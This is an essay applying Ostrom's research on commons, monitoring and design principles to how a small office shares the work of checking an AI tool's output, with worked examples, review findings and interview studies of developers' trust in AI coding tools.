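# Peer groups and trust in AI output: what research on commons and mutual aid predicts

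## Commons, informal rules and reliance on AI

People who share a fishery, a forest or an irrigation canal often make their own rules for using it and enforce them themselves. Since the 1980s a large body of research, much of it building on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, has described how such groups do this and why some fail. Groups who use AI at work face a problem that looks similar. Suppose ten colleagues in a purchasing office use the same AI tool to summarise contracts, draft letters and answer questions about regulations. Most of its answers are right, but the wrong ones usually read just as smoothly. No manager has said which answers must be checked before the office acts on them, and checking everything would take more time than the tool saves. The colleagues have to work out what to check among themselves, by swapping stories, copying one another and occasionally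 complaining about someone who let a mistake through.

It is unclear how far research on the commons explains what such a group will do, because nobody seems to have tested the comparison as a whole. There is good evidence on fisheries and canals, and a separate literature on how people use AI advice, but for now only inference connects the two.

### What the ten colleagues are trying to get right

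Researchers who study AI advice distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies in which people made decisions with AI advice, defines trust as what users believe or feel about a system and reliance as their observable acceptance or rejection of its advice. The two can easily differ. Someone may distrust a tool but have to use it anyway, or may think highly of it mainly because it tends to agree with them.

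Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. Counting how often people follow the tool doesn't measure either. If the office's tool is right 90 times in 100, a colleague who accepts everything is right 90 times but also accepts all ten errors. Raees and Papangelis therefore reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and who act on the difference. That standard is demanding, and attempts to help people reach it have had mixed results. The interventions had a positive effect in seven of the reviewed studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six.

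Calibration, a more modest aim, is the match between how much people trust a tool on a kind of task and how often it gets that kind of task right. A well-calibrated colleague might know that the tool summarises delivery terms correctly 98 times in 100 but gets renewal dates right only 70 times in 100, without knowing which of today's renewal dates are wrong. With that knowledge, the colleague can decide which kinds of answer are worth checking against an independent source, such as the contract itself.

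If the colleagues come to expect one another to look up every renewal date, and criticise anyone who skips it, they have made an informal institution. Helmke and Levitsky (2004), in *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*, use the term for socially shared rules that people create, communicate and enforce outside official channels. Enforcement distinguishes such a rule from a habit, such as ten people each looking up dates because they happen to be careful. To explain why groups make rules, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, draw on the economic historian Douglass North's view that institutions reduce uncertainty. When people can predict what others will do, they find it easier to trust them and to return favours.

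Research on mutual aid also applies to the office. Mutual aid is help that members of a group give one another, rather than help from an outside provider. One form is the peer-support group, in which people with the same problem help one another from experience, without professional authority, as members of Alcoholics Anonymous do. Ten people trying to learn where a tool fails need some of the restraint and enforcement that the commons literature mostly covers, and some of the pooling of experience that peer support is mostly about.

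### Hardin's tragedy and Ostrom's reply

The best-known account of shared resources, the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons", is pessimistic. It describes a pasture open to all, where each herder gains the whole value of an extra animal but all the herders share the damage from the extra grazing. In an example with invented figures, ten herders share a pasture that is already full. One more cow is worth 100 to its owner and does 200 worth of damage to the grazing, or 20 to each herder. The owner comes out 80 ahead and so adds the cow. The other herders reason the same way, and once all ten have added a cow, each has gained 100 and lost 200. Foreseeing this does not help, because a herder who holds back alone still suffers from the other nine extra cows. Hardin concluded that the remedy had to come from outside, as state control or private property.

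Hardin's pasture is an example of what Ostrom called a common-pool resource. In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, the second chapter of her book on the subject, she defines it as a natural or man-made resource system large enough to make it costly, though not impossible, to exclude people from its benefits. Her examples include fishing grounds, parking garages and mainframe computers. What people take out of such a system leaves less for others, since "the fish harvested by one boat are not there for someone else." Upkeep, however, benefits everyone who uses the system. When somebody clears the silt from a canal, the farmers who stayed at home benefit too. Getting members to contribute to something that benefits all is the provision problem, and it arises equally with things that use does not deplete. Ostrom's example is a weather forecast,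 which somebody has to produce even though one person's use of it takes nothing from anyone else.

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) answered Hardin mainly with cases. Villagers in Switzerland and Japan and irrigators in Spain and the Philippines had run shared meadows, forests and canals under their own rules for between a hundred and a thousand years. She argued that Hardin had mistaken one possible situation for the general one. She did not claim that users always succeed, and she gave a chapter to groups that failed. As she later explained in a chapter for Ingram and Hong (2009), *Property Rights and Land Policies*, the formal models behind the tragedy assume that people decide independently, that they cannot change the situation they are in, and that nobody enforces agreements. Real herders and fishers talk to one another, and even in laboratory games people stop overharvesting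 once they can speak face to face. Governments do not always do better than users, either. As evidence, Ostrom's (2009) Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, cites large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and of forests around the world.

The cases left a theoretical puzzle, though. Everyone shares the benefits of rules and their enforcement, including people who do none of the work. Whoever guards the canal at night loses sleep, for example, while everybody gets the water. If people are too self-interested to limit their own grazing, why would they make rules, watch their neighbours and punish those who break them? Ostrom answers this by looking closely at what people lose and gain by monitoring each other.

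### Why watching is cheap on a Valencian canal

The land around Valencia gets little rain, and its farmers depend on canals from the Turia River. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two of the canals met in a monastery to approve written regulations on who had a right to water, how they would share it in good years and bad, and what fines rule-breakers would pay.

When water is low, as it usually is, the farms along a channel take turns in a fixed order from its head to its tail. Each farmer opens the gate and takes as much water as the crops need. There is no time limit, but farmers may not waste water. Anyone who is not ready when the water arrives loses the turn and waits for the next round.

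These rules have the useful side effect of leading farmers to monitor one another. Nobody can tell exactly when a turn will come, because that depends on the flow in the canal and on how much water the farmers upstream need. So a farmer who expects water soon finds work to do in the fields near the canal. From there it is easy to watch both the farmer ahead and the ditch-rider, the guard whom the farmers pay to patrol the canal. If the farmer ahead wastes water, the next farmer, who will have to wait longer, can see it. Ostrom finds the same pattern in irrigation rotations generally. A farmer near the end of a turn would like to run over, and the next in line would like to start early, but the presence of each deters the other without any extra effort spent on monitoring.

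The watcher can gain in other ways too. Ostrom draws on fifteenth-century records of fines from Castellón, an irrigation area with a similar organisation, where the accuser received a third of the fine. More generally, a person who catches a rule-breaker gains standing as a protector of the commons. Ostrom's more original point is that watchers benefit even when they catch nobody. Most farmers will keep a burdensome rule as long as they believe that most others keep it, but none wants to be the only fool who does, so each needs to know how the others behave. Earlier theorists had assumed that getting this information took no effort. On a real canal somebody has to go and look, and a farmer who sees no violations learns that it is safe to go on obeying.

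The Castellón books record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, most of them for a few pennies at most, and two-thirds of the people fined in a year never appeared again. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators had some 25 chances each per year to steal water, or 25,000 in all, against roughly 200 recorded thefts, a rate of 0.8 per cent. This counts only thefts that somebody saw and reported. Ostrom notes that even four times the recorded rate would be remarkably low, but the true rate cannot be worked out from the fine books. The books do show that neighbours had help from guards, who began about two-thirds of the actions, while farmers began the rest.

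Monitoring of this kind takes little effort only if breaches are visible to people who are already there for their own reasons, and those people gain by looking. The Swiss village of Törbel met both conditions with a different rule, dating from 1517, that no citizen could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. The herdsmen had to count the cows anyway, because each family's share of the cheese depended on the number it sent, and the official in charge kept half of any fine. *Successfully Governing the Commons* (Trawick, 2001) describes a village in the Peruvian Andes whose irrigation rules are fair and transparent enough to give people a strong incentive to obey. Its farmers water one section of land at a time, so everyone can see who is irrigating. Where the rules do not bring the watcher to the spot, monitoring takes more effort. During a severe drought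 in the Japanese village of Shiwa, the temptation to break the dikes was so strong that every adult man patrolled them every night.

The purchasing office meets neither condition without some effort, though this is an inference, not a research finding. A letter based on an unchecked AI answer looks the same as one based on a checked answer, so colleagues don't see the breach. The answer may also be a hidden failure, an error that looks correct to the person who receives it, in which case even the person who skipped the check learns nothing from skipping it. Anyone who verifies another person's letter loses an hour of their own work, while the benefit goes mostly to the rest of the office.

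Unlike the office, Valencia's farmers also have elected officers, paid guards and a water court that has met on Thursdays outside the cathedral for centuries. These institutions are self-made but hardly informal in Helmke and Levitsky's sense. Ten people in an office are more like the inshore fishers Ostrom also describes, who agree on fishing grounds and equipment without setting up any formal authority.

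### The eight design principles

Ostrom first hoped to find the specific rules that make a commons last. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, she recalls spending weeks rereading cases and redoing statistics, but the successful groups had no specific rules in common. Even neighbouring Spanish irrigation areas shared out water in different ways. The successful groups were alike at a more general level, in the kinds of rules they had and in who made and enforced them. She called these regularities the eight design principles, and she did not assume that the farmers had them consciously in mind.

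1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Members who hold back can then be confident that strangers will not carry off what they saved.
2. Rules that fit: the rules suit local conditions, and what members get is in proportion to what they put in. People refuse to go on obeying rules that let others take much and give little.
3. Collective choice: most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. They know the place, and they notice first when conditions change.
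4. Monitoring: monitors watch both the state of the resource and the conduct of its users, and they are users themselves or answer to them. Those who obey can then see that they are not alone in it.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start mild and grow with repeated or serious breaches. A token fine tells offenders that others noticed, without embittering someone who slipped once in a bad week.
6. Conflict resolution: members can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home. Even a plain rule, such as one worker per household on canal-cleaning day, leaves room to argue about whether a child of nine counts.
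7. Recognition: outside authorities accept the group's right to make its own rules. Otherwise anyone who dislikes a rule can go over the group's head.
8. Nested layers: in large systems, small groups sit inside larger ones. Farmers on a side channel and farmers who share the main canal have different problems to solve.

The first five support one another. Members who write their own rules tend to write ones they can enforce. Rules that are easy to enforce take little effort to monitor, and monitoring reassures each member that the rest are complying. Ostrom argues that under those circumstances people can safely promise to keep the rules in all but dire emergencies, as long as the others do the same. Mild first penalties help in a similar way, by showing the offender that somebody was watching and that the next offender will probably be caught too. They would not deter someone who weighed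 only gains and losses, since stolen water could save a whole season's crop.

In 1990 Ostrom called her list of principles "quite speculative" and declined to say that any of them was necessary for success. She had drawn the list from a small number of cases and used the same cases to illustrate it, so the principles still needed to be tested on other people's data.

### How well the principles have held up

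Cox and colleagues did the broadest review of Ostrom's principles. They collected 91 studies published after her book that were relevant to the principles, whether or not they mentioned them, and scored each from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so a good part of the opposition came from argument rather than fieldwork.

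For each of 77 individual cases, they then recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether each principle was present. They split three of the principles in two, which makes eleven in all. A case counts in a principle's favour if the group succeeded with it or failed without it.

| Principle | Successes with / without it | Failures with / without it | Supporting cases per opposing case |
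|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear boundaries around the users | 31 / 2 | 8 / 22 | 5.3 |
| 1b. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 / 4 | 9 / 7 | 2.2 |
| 2a. Rules fit local conditions | 20 / 0 | 5 / 5 | 5.0 |
| 2b. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 / 1 | 1 / 9 | 10.0 |
| 3. Users can change the rules | 20 / 6 | 7 / 16 | 2.8 |
| 4a. Monitors are present | 32 / 3 | 10 / 18 | 3.8 |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 / 2 | 1 / 8 | 11.7 |
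| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 / 4 | 7 / 12 | 2.3 |
| 6. Cheap ways to settle conflicts | 26 / 2 | 8 / 6 | 3.2 |
| 7. Outside recognition | 28 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 2.2 |
| 8. Nested layers | 27 / 4 | 13 / 7 | 2.0 |

Every principle has at least twice as many cases for it as against it, and all but the eighth are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The two monitoring rows are the most relevant to a group without a manager. Ten of the 28 failed groups in row 4a had monitors, so monitoring did not guarantee success. Only one of the nine failed groups in row 4b had monitors who were users or answered to users. Two forests in Nepal show the difference. In one, households paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, users did not supervise them, and people were beginning to cut too much timber by the end of the study.

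The numbers are less reliable than they look in a table. Many authors did not mention every principle, so some rows rest on few cases, with only 22 for proportional benefits. The coders also accepted each author's judgment of whether a principle was present, and knowing that a village succeeded may lead a researcher to judge its rules well fitted. Causation can also be reversed. In a study of 95 community forests in India, villages with guards had forests in worse condition, and the researchers concluded that villagers hired guards because their forests were in trouble.

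Critics have raised objections that counting cases cannot settle. The most common concerns boundaries. A principle that calls for sharp boundaries seems too rigid for West African herders, for instance, who share overlapping zones and negotiate access as the need arises. Another objection concerns penalties. In the Nkayi District of Zimbabwe, the social scientist Frances Cleaver found that people would rather spend a long time negotiating consensus than impose sanctions. The village that apparently managed its water best also stood out for its other joint activities and its cheerful social occasions. A small office where people like one another may resemble Nkayi more than Castellón.

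Testing the principles one at a time also leaves out Ostrom's argument that they work together. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases using a stricter definition of success, which required that the resource had not deteriorated and that the users had no problems of conflict or trust. The 39 successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the eleven features in the table, compared with 4.3 for the failures. Among irrigation systems, 30 per cent of those with fewer than six features succeeded, compared with 86 per cent of those with more than nine.

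The team then used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for the combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. No single principle was enough for success. The best predictors in any setting were the two parts of the second principle, which are rules that fit local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions. Adding graduated sanctions raised the odds of success further. These results call for some caution because only 27 of the 69 cases had information on every feature, and the combinations linked to success changed when the researchers used different assumptions about the missing data. They also coded some cases differently from Cox and colleagues on the same principles, which suggests that whether a village "has" a principle is partly a matter of judgement.

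The other things a group needed depended on how easily its members could see what was going on. Monitoring mattered most where the resource stays put or runs in a fixed channel. Farmers at the tail end of an irrigation system, especially on a steep slope, can see why they have no water just by looking upstream. Boats that chase mobile fish over open sea are much harder to watch, and there a clear rule about who belonged to the group mattered more. Baggio and colleagues left out groundwater, where users cannot easily see the water level or a neighbour's pumping. Groundwater may therefore be closer to the ten colleagues' situation than any canal is.

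## What a group of AI users shares

The AI tool is the most obvious thing the ten purchasing colleagues share. Unlike with a common pasture, one person's heavy use hardly reduces what is left for the others, and the company that owns the tool can shut out anyone who doesn't pay.

Commons researchers classify goods by how hard it is to exclude people from using them and by how much one person's use reduces what is left for others (subtractability). These two attributes also define a common-pool resource. In her Nobel lecture, Ostrom treats both as matters of degree and distinguishes four broad types of goods.

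| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves others about as much |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to keep people out | Common-pool resource: fishery, forest, groundwater | Public good: weather forecast, national defence |
| Easy to keep people out | Private good: food, clothing, a car | Toll or club good: theatre, private club, day-care centre |

A commercial AI model is closest to a club good. The colleagues cannot deplete it by using it, so they do not need rules to ration it.

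That can change with the terms of use. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) points out that whether a good is excludable or subtractable depends on the technology and institutions around it. Suppose the office's subscription allows 2,000 requests a month for the whole team. A colleague who uses 900 on the first day leaves 1,100 for the other nine, so the allowance is a common-pool resource within the team. If the company instead gives every account its own limit, each allowance is a private good, and one colleague's use no longer reduces what the others have.

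Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then download a copy without leaving less for others, which makes the weights a public good. But running the model takes computing power, and if all ten colleagues run it on one office server, they can slow each other down.

Publishing a model's weights does not make it a commons in Ostrom's sense. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, separate the type of good from the arrangement for owning it. Common property belongs to a defined group that makes the rules and can exclude others, a right nobody has under open access. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies the distinction to AI and argues that people who download open weights usually have no say over the data, computing power and documentation behind the model. Subscribers have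 even less control, since the owner can change the model without asking them.

### Knowledge as a commons

The colleagues can govern mostly their knowledge about the tool and the work of producing that knowledge. Knowledge seems a poor candidate for a commons because using it does not deplete it. Levine, who wrote a chapter for Hess and Ostrom's later book *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, quotes Thomas Jefferson: "he who receives an idea from me, receives instruction himself without lessening mine." Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts the comparison with traditional commons but insists that the two are fundamentally different.

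Hess and Ostrom divide knowledge into ideas, artifacts such as articles and databases, and facilities such as libraries and computers. Ideas are pure public goods. Artifacts and facilities need upkeep, and an hour someone spends correcting a database can't be spent on anything else. As Garrido-Merchán summarises their later argument, people can treat knowledge as a commons because the labour and infrastructure that keep it reliable can run short.

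The legal scholars Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg developed this idea into a method for case studies. People have to construct the boundaries of a knowledge commons, unlike those of a lake, and they often produce the shared thing by sharing it. Researchers who use the method therefore ask how a group draws its boundaries, who contributes, how open it is and what comes of it. More recently, *Governing the Digital Commons*, by Sanfilippo, Frischmann and colleagues, describes digital commons as the joint production of data, cultural products and community. This description suits the purchasing office better than the picture of a pasture does, because a list of the tool's known failures doesn't exist until somebody starts writing it.

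Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy extends the tradition to AI as a whole. It pairs each of five layers of resources (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) with each of Ostrom's eight principles, giving forty combinations. Most of its examples are organisations that hold AI resources collectively, such as data cooperatives and public supercomputing centres. Ten people with a subscription are not such an organisation, but they come closest in the layer of knowledge and evaluation, which includes benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. An office's record of what its tool gets wrong is a small benchmark. Anyone can use a benchmark without diminishing it, but it loses its value if nobody maintains it, for instance once developers have trained models on its questions.

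Graduated sanctions are among the least developed parts of the taxonomy. Garrido-Merchán finds that AI commons have few ways to deal with members who take without contributing, short of expelling them. This finding, which Garrido-Merchán calls "a map, not a measurement," is a qualitative judgement based on published work.

### Tested knowledge of where the tool fails

Suppose one of ten colleagues checks fifty renewal dates against the original contracts and finds that the tool got fifteen wrong. Once she tells the others, all ten know to distrust the tool's renewal dates. Overuse can't deplete this finding. The difficulty is provision, because she spent a day on the check and the other nine benefit even if they never test anything. If everyone waits for somebody else to test the tool, the group's list of known errors stays empty.

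Judging by research on other commons, the design principles seem to apply unevenly here. The office has no reason to restrict who reads the list, but it matters who may write on it, because a careless entry saying that the tool is safe on delivery terms could mislead all ten. Following the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, Williams (2026) holds in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* that every commons needs protection both from people who exploit it for private gain and from "incompetents", whose contributions do more harm than good. Projects such as Linux therefore assess contributions before accepting them.

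The principle that benefits should match contributions would suggest counting testing as part of the job, so that testers don't fall behind. Collective choice also helps, because the people who use the tool know which tasks are worth testing. Monitoring here mostly means retesting old entries to see if they still hold. Penalties are of little use, because a colleague who reports no failures may not have met any.

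### The labour of checking

Checking a particular answer is a separate job from testing the tool in general. In an invented example, all ten colleagues rely on the same AI answer about an import rule, and answers of this kind are wrong 10 per cent of the time. An undetected error later causes each person 40 minutes of repair work, while a check takes 12 minutes and always finds any error. Checking saves each person an average of 4 minutes of repair work, so no one has a personal incentive to spend 12 minutes on it, even though sharing the result would save the group an average of 40 minutes.

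For each colleague, the expected loss from an unchecked answer is 10 per cent of 40 minutes, or 4 minutes. Checking takes 12 minutes and saves the checker only 4, so nobody checks. But if one colleague checked and shared the result with everyone, the group would save 40 minutes. If the colleagues take turns and report what they find, each spends an average of 1.2 minutes per answer and saves 4.

However, each colleague would do even better by skipping a turn. The table shows how many minutes one colleague gains or loses over a round of ten such answers.

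| | The other nine take their turns | The other nine never check |
|---|---|---|
| This colleague takes a turn | +28 | −8 |
| This colleague skips it | +36 | 0 |

Each person comes out 8 minutes ahead by skipping, whatever the others do. But if all ten skip, each ends up with 0 minutes instead of 28. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

The dilemma arises when an error would take up between 12 and 120 minutes of each person's time. In that range, a check is worth making for the group but not for one person alone, so sharing the work matters. Above 120 minutes, a check would be worth making even for someone working alone, and the likelier waste would be ten people separately making the same check. Below 12 minutes, a check would not be worth making even for the whole group.

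The value of a check also depends on how much one person's finding helps the others. Colleagues often ask similar questions about different contracts, so what one of them learns applies only partly to the rest. If a fraction *t* of the benefit carries over to each of the other nine, one check is worth 4 minutes to the checker and 4*t* minutes to each of the others, or 4 + 36*t* in all. That exceeds the 12 minutes the check takes only if *t* is more than about 0.22. A finding that the tool confuses the end of a contract with its renewal date probably carries over well. A finding that the date on page six is wrong doesn't help anyone working on another contract, and a finding that the checker keeps private has a *t* of zero.

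Imperfect checks raise the threshold for *t*. If a check catches only half of the errors, it is worth 2 + 18*t*, and *t* has to exceed about 0.56. This case is probably more realistic where many errors are hidden failures.

Checking is a provision problem, and most of the principles that bear on it concern fairness and enforcement. A rota matches the work people put in to the benefit they get. For monitoring, each checker could note the page or regulation they consulted, which takes seconds and leaves a record others can see. A reminder might be enough for a first missed turn, with a firmer response if the person keeps missing turns.

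However, somebody has to draw up the rota and make sure people follow it. Why anyone would make rules or enforce them is an old puzzle, which Hess and Ostrom call the second- and third-level dilemmas. If someone spent 3 minutes confirming each check, the group would still save time overall, spending 15 minutes to save 40. But the person doing the confirming would get only a tenth of the benefit.

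### Reviewers' attention

Offices often assign checking to one person. Suppose an experienced colleague reads every letter before it goes out. Someone who sends her an AI draft without checking it saves 12 minutes and adds at least that much to her day. An hour she spends on one person's drafts can't be spent on anyone else's, and she can't easily turn colleagues away, since reading their letters is her job. Her attention is therefore much closer to a common-pool resource than the AI model is, and the danger is that her colleagues will overuse it.

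Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, make this argument about software projects, where contributors use AI to produce changes faster than reviewers can assess them. Better models don't necessarily solve the problem, because total review time grows with the number of contributions as long as a person has to approve some part of each one. Even accurate AI-written reports can overwhelm a project's maintainers. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026) describes a similar "reviewer attention budget" in science, which authors can use up, leaving less for others. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), software projects' policies increasingly treat reviewers' attention as something to protect.

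Overload is harder to see in a reviewer than in a pasture, which turns brown when it is overgrazed. An overloaded reviewer may just read faster and miss more. In the mathematical model of scientific publishing in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026), even a moderate rise in the randomness of reviewers' judgements lowers the quality of accepted papers by 14 per cent. Quality could fall in the same way in the office without anyone noticing, because the letters would still go out with the reviewer's approval.

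The principles that limit use are most relevant here. Baltes and colleagues translate all eight principles into proposals for software teams. To set a clear boundary, they propose a rule about what a contribution must include before anyone reviews it, such as a statement of which parts the contributor checked and how. To fit local conditions, a correction to the documentation would need less evidence than a change to the login system. They also want managers to credit reviewing in performance evaluations, because rewarding people for the number of contributions overlooks reviewers' work. They ask projects to measure review effort and defects before and after adopting these proposals.

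The equivalent in the purchasing office might be a note with every draft listing the sources of its dates. That would shift the 12 minutes of work back to the person who saved them, but it would not supply new reviewers. Baltes and colleagues stress that junior staff need working time to learn reviewing alongside experienced reviewers, so reviewers' attention also has a provision problem.

### The credibility of common documents

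The office also has a folder of standard clauses and answers to common questions. People use it without checking anything because it has always been reliable, and this saves time every day. If a colleague pastes in an unchecked AI answer, it benefits from the same trust because it looks like all the other entries.

Suppose the folder holds 200 answers, and over a year colleagues add five wrong ones without checking them. They save 12 minutes on each, an hour in all. When someone discovers the errors, nobody can tell which other answers were also added unchecked. Checking all 200 would take 40 hours, and until somebody does, everyone who uses the folder has to doubt every answer in it.

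In commons terms this is pollution, which Hess and Ostrom list with congestion and overuse as a danger to common-pool resources. Wikipedia has faced it on a large scale. The Community Data Science Collective's *New Research Brief* lists vandalism, misinformation and partisan attacks on Wikipedia's credibility among the threats to the encyclopedia. In online discussions that Baltes and colleagues studied, software developers reported that public tutorials and documentation were getting worse. Beginners are especially exposed, since they may copy an error before they know enough to recognise it.

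The folder stays credible only if colleagues leave out what they haven't checked and somebody corrects old entries. A boundary around what may go in would probably help more than one around who may read it. Monitoring the resource would mean rechecking a sample of entries now and then. If each entry carries a name and a source, colleagues can trace an error to a person, which makes graduated sanctions more practical here than for the list of known failures.

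### Hila's delegation-verification dilemma

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, offers the most direct account of how individual habits of checking add up to a group problem. The paper begins with five strategies that a person can adopt towards AI output:

- Reflective augmentation: the user looks for objections and accepts a conclusion only after working through the reasons independently.
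- Collaborative synthesis: the user sets the goals, and the two develop the result over several rounds.
- Supervisory verification: the AI produces a draft, and the user audits it before using it.
- Selective offloading: the user switches between the other strategies, delegating when little is at stake and checking when much is.
- Instrumental delegation: the user accepts the output by default, unless an error is obvious.

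In Hila's model, people switch strategies depending on how competent the AI seems, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Someone who mainly wants to get through the work and rarely notices an error is likely to settle into delegation. That is sensible given what they see, but errors may take a long time to surface because the output is fluent and sounds confident.

Hila then models two users in a prisoner's dilemma. Each can be responsible, which means checking when a task requires it, or delegative. A delegative user with a responsible partner gets the highest payoff, followed by two responsible users, two delegative users, and a responsible user with a delegative partner. The office's round of ten answers produces the same order, with payoffs of 36, 28, 0 and −8. Hila assumes this order and does not derive it from error rates or the effort of checking. In the office,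 it would no longer hold if each person lost more than 120 minutes to an error.

Delegation can also reinforce itself, because careful users produce less than their colleagues and come under pressure to stop checking. Hila adapts the economist Brian Arthur's theory of technological lock-in, in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. In Hila's version, a user's payoff is the quality of the results divided by the effort they take, plus a bonus for doing what others do. Past some level of adoption, quality begins to fall because errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the output, but the bonus can keep them delegating.

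Hila proposes two remedies: discussion among users, and rules and penalties from the organisations they belong to. Discussion should work more easily in a second game, about whether members of a small group disclose their AI use and record where their material came from. Everyone does best if all members do this, and nobody then gains by stopping. The group can still stay silent, because disclosing alone is worse than staying silent with the rest, but talking about it may be enough to change that.

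The prisoner's dilemma is harder to solve, because a promise to check AI output does not make skipping the check less tempting. Here Hila relies on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who argue seriously about what is right take on obligations to one another. But colleagues who only see that others get more done with AI, without such discussion, may conclude that they should delegate more too.

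If the payoffs have the order Hila gives them, individually sensible choices leave the group worse off. The paper supports its other claims by argument alone, without data or simulation, and it doesn't measure any of the influences on users that appear in its equations.

The laboratory games that Ostrom cited against Hardin provide independent evidence that talking helps, though they did not involve AI. Ostrom and two colleagues gave eight people tokens to divide between a safe investment and a shared resource. The group would earn most by putting 36 tokens in total into the shared resource, while standard theory predicted 64. Without communication, players put in more than 64. Once they could talk face to face between rounds, their joint earnings rose substantially, although their choices stayed private and nobody enforced their promises. Groups that talked and chose their own system of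 fines earned 90 per cent of the maximum. In Colombian villages, people who could talk used a simulated forest less than people under an imposed limit with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection.

This supports Hila's first remedy, but the players had important information that the purchasing colleagues would lack. The players learned the group's total after every round, so they knew when somebody had broken the agreement and could complain about it. The colleagues would see no such total, because the errors they fail to catch don't appear anywhere.

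### Do the principles fit online groups?

Many people who use AI tools compare notes with strangers on the internet. The Community Data Science Collective's *On The Challenges of Governing the Online Commons*, a blog post about online platforms, questions whether Ostrom's principles can apply unchanged to such groups. The farmers and villagers she studied lived side by side for generations and expected their children to inherit the land. They had similar interests and depended on one another in many ways, so a good reputation was valuable. Ostrom had also chosen these cases because they had lasted. Online, people are scattered and often anonymous, and their commitment varies. The post concludes that the principles need adapting, particularly to deal with power differences and people who set out to do harm.

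The point about selection is somewhat weaker than it was in 1990, because the later reviews by Cox, Baggio and their colleagues included groups that failed. The groups in those reviews still managed natural resources, but online communities have also succeeded. Volunteers who mostly never met built Linux, and Garrido-Merchán cites a large study of open-source software by Schweik and English, in which the projects that lasted had clear governance, active maintenance and low barriers to contribution. Some of Ostrom's findings therefore seem to apply online too.

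The point about stable membership is harder to answer. In the checking example, a colleague who takes the first turn spends 12 minutes today in return for nine checks that others will make later. This is reasonable if the colleagues will still share an office next month, but a forum member who may never return has much less reason to go first.

The purchasing office is closer to the village in this respect, but people change jobs. Equal turns also would not be equal contributions, because a colleague who knows contract law may need 5 minutes for a check that takes another person half an hour. A large forum has many more people testing the tool, but they use it for different work, which lowers *t*. Readers also often can't tell whether the person reporting a result knew how to check it.

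## How users exchange experience of AI tools

A colleague who finds that an AI tool misreads renewal dates can show the others on her screen, tell them about it over lunch, send them the prompt to try, or click a button that marks the answer as bad. A demonstration lets the others see how the failure happens, and the prompt lets them reproduce it, but a bad mark shows only that someone was unhappy with the answer. Her standing also matters, since the office would take a warning about contract law more seriously from someone with legal training.

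Most research on such exchanges consists of interviews and counts of forum posts. These clearly show what users tell each other, but they are poor evidence of whether users get better at judging when to rely on AI.

### Developers comparing notes in 2022

The most detailed account is *It would work for me too* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), based on interviews with 17 software developers in July and August 2022. The interviews covered how online communities affected the developers' trust in early AI coding tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. Far more capable tools have since replaced these, so the developers' opinions of particular products are out of date, but their comments on which user reports were useful are probably less dated.

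The developers wanted to watch somebody use a tool on a real project with many files rather than a puzzle chosen to show it off. They also wanted to see it fail. One developer who introduced friends to Copilot always showed it writing a complex function in one programming language and then getting stuck on basic web-page code in another. They wanted details of the setup too, including the prompt, settings and other software, because many would not decide how far to trust a tool until they had repeated the result themselves.

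Cheng and colleagues call this route to trust "collective sensemaking". Each user sees only a small part of what a versatile tool can do, and other people's reports fill in some of the rest. Several developers said that such reports had changed what they did. One learned from other users that Kite handled some programming languages badly, and decided to stick to a single language. Another spent more time verifying code after reading about a security breach that Copilot's code had caused. A third had read that Tabnine wrote 20 to 30 per cent of the code in a file, found that it mostly just finished lines, and stopped using it. If finishing lines was still useful, the exaggerated report led to underreliance.

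In some discussions, users also tried to explain a failure. They posted the strange output with the surrounding code, guessed at the cause and suggested experiments to test the guess. An explanation is easier to apply to other people's work than a report of the failure alone.

The second route, which the researchers call "community heuristics", helps people judge specific code. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, readers can see how many people voted for a solution, whether it worked for the person who asked, what objections others raised and how much the author has contributed before. Copilot's suggestions came with none of this information. The signals sometimes conflict, and readers may have reason to reject a popular solution. One developer pointed out that a thousand people may vote for a solution while two or three security specialists warn against it in the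 comments.

In 11 further sessions, the team showed developers mock-ups of a Copilot with such signals built in. A pop-up showed how many other users had accepted, edited or rejected the same suggestion, with a breakdown by job title. One participant, told that 578 people had at least seen a piece of code, was ready to "take advantage of it as well". Another objected that other people's acceptance had nothing to do with whether the code would work in their own program. A third often rejected suggestions just because they were experimenting. Acceptance counts mix these motives and can't show how many of the people who accepted a suggestion had checked it.

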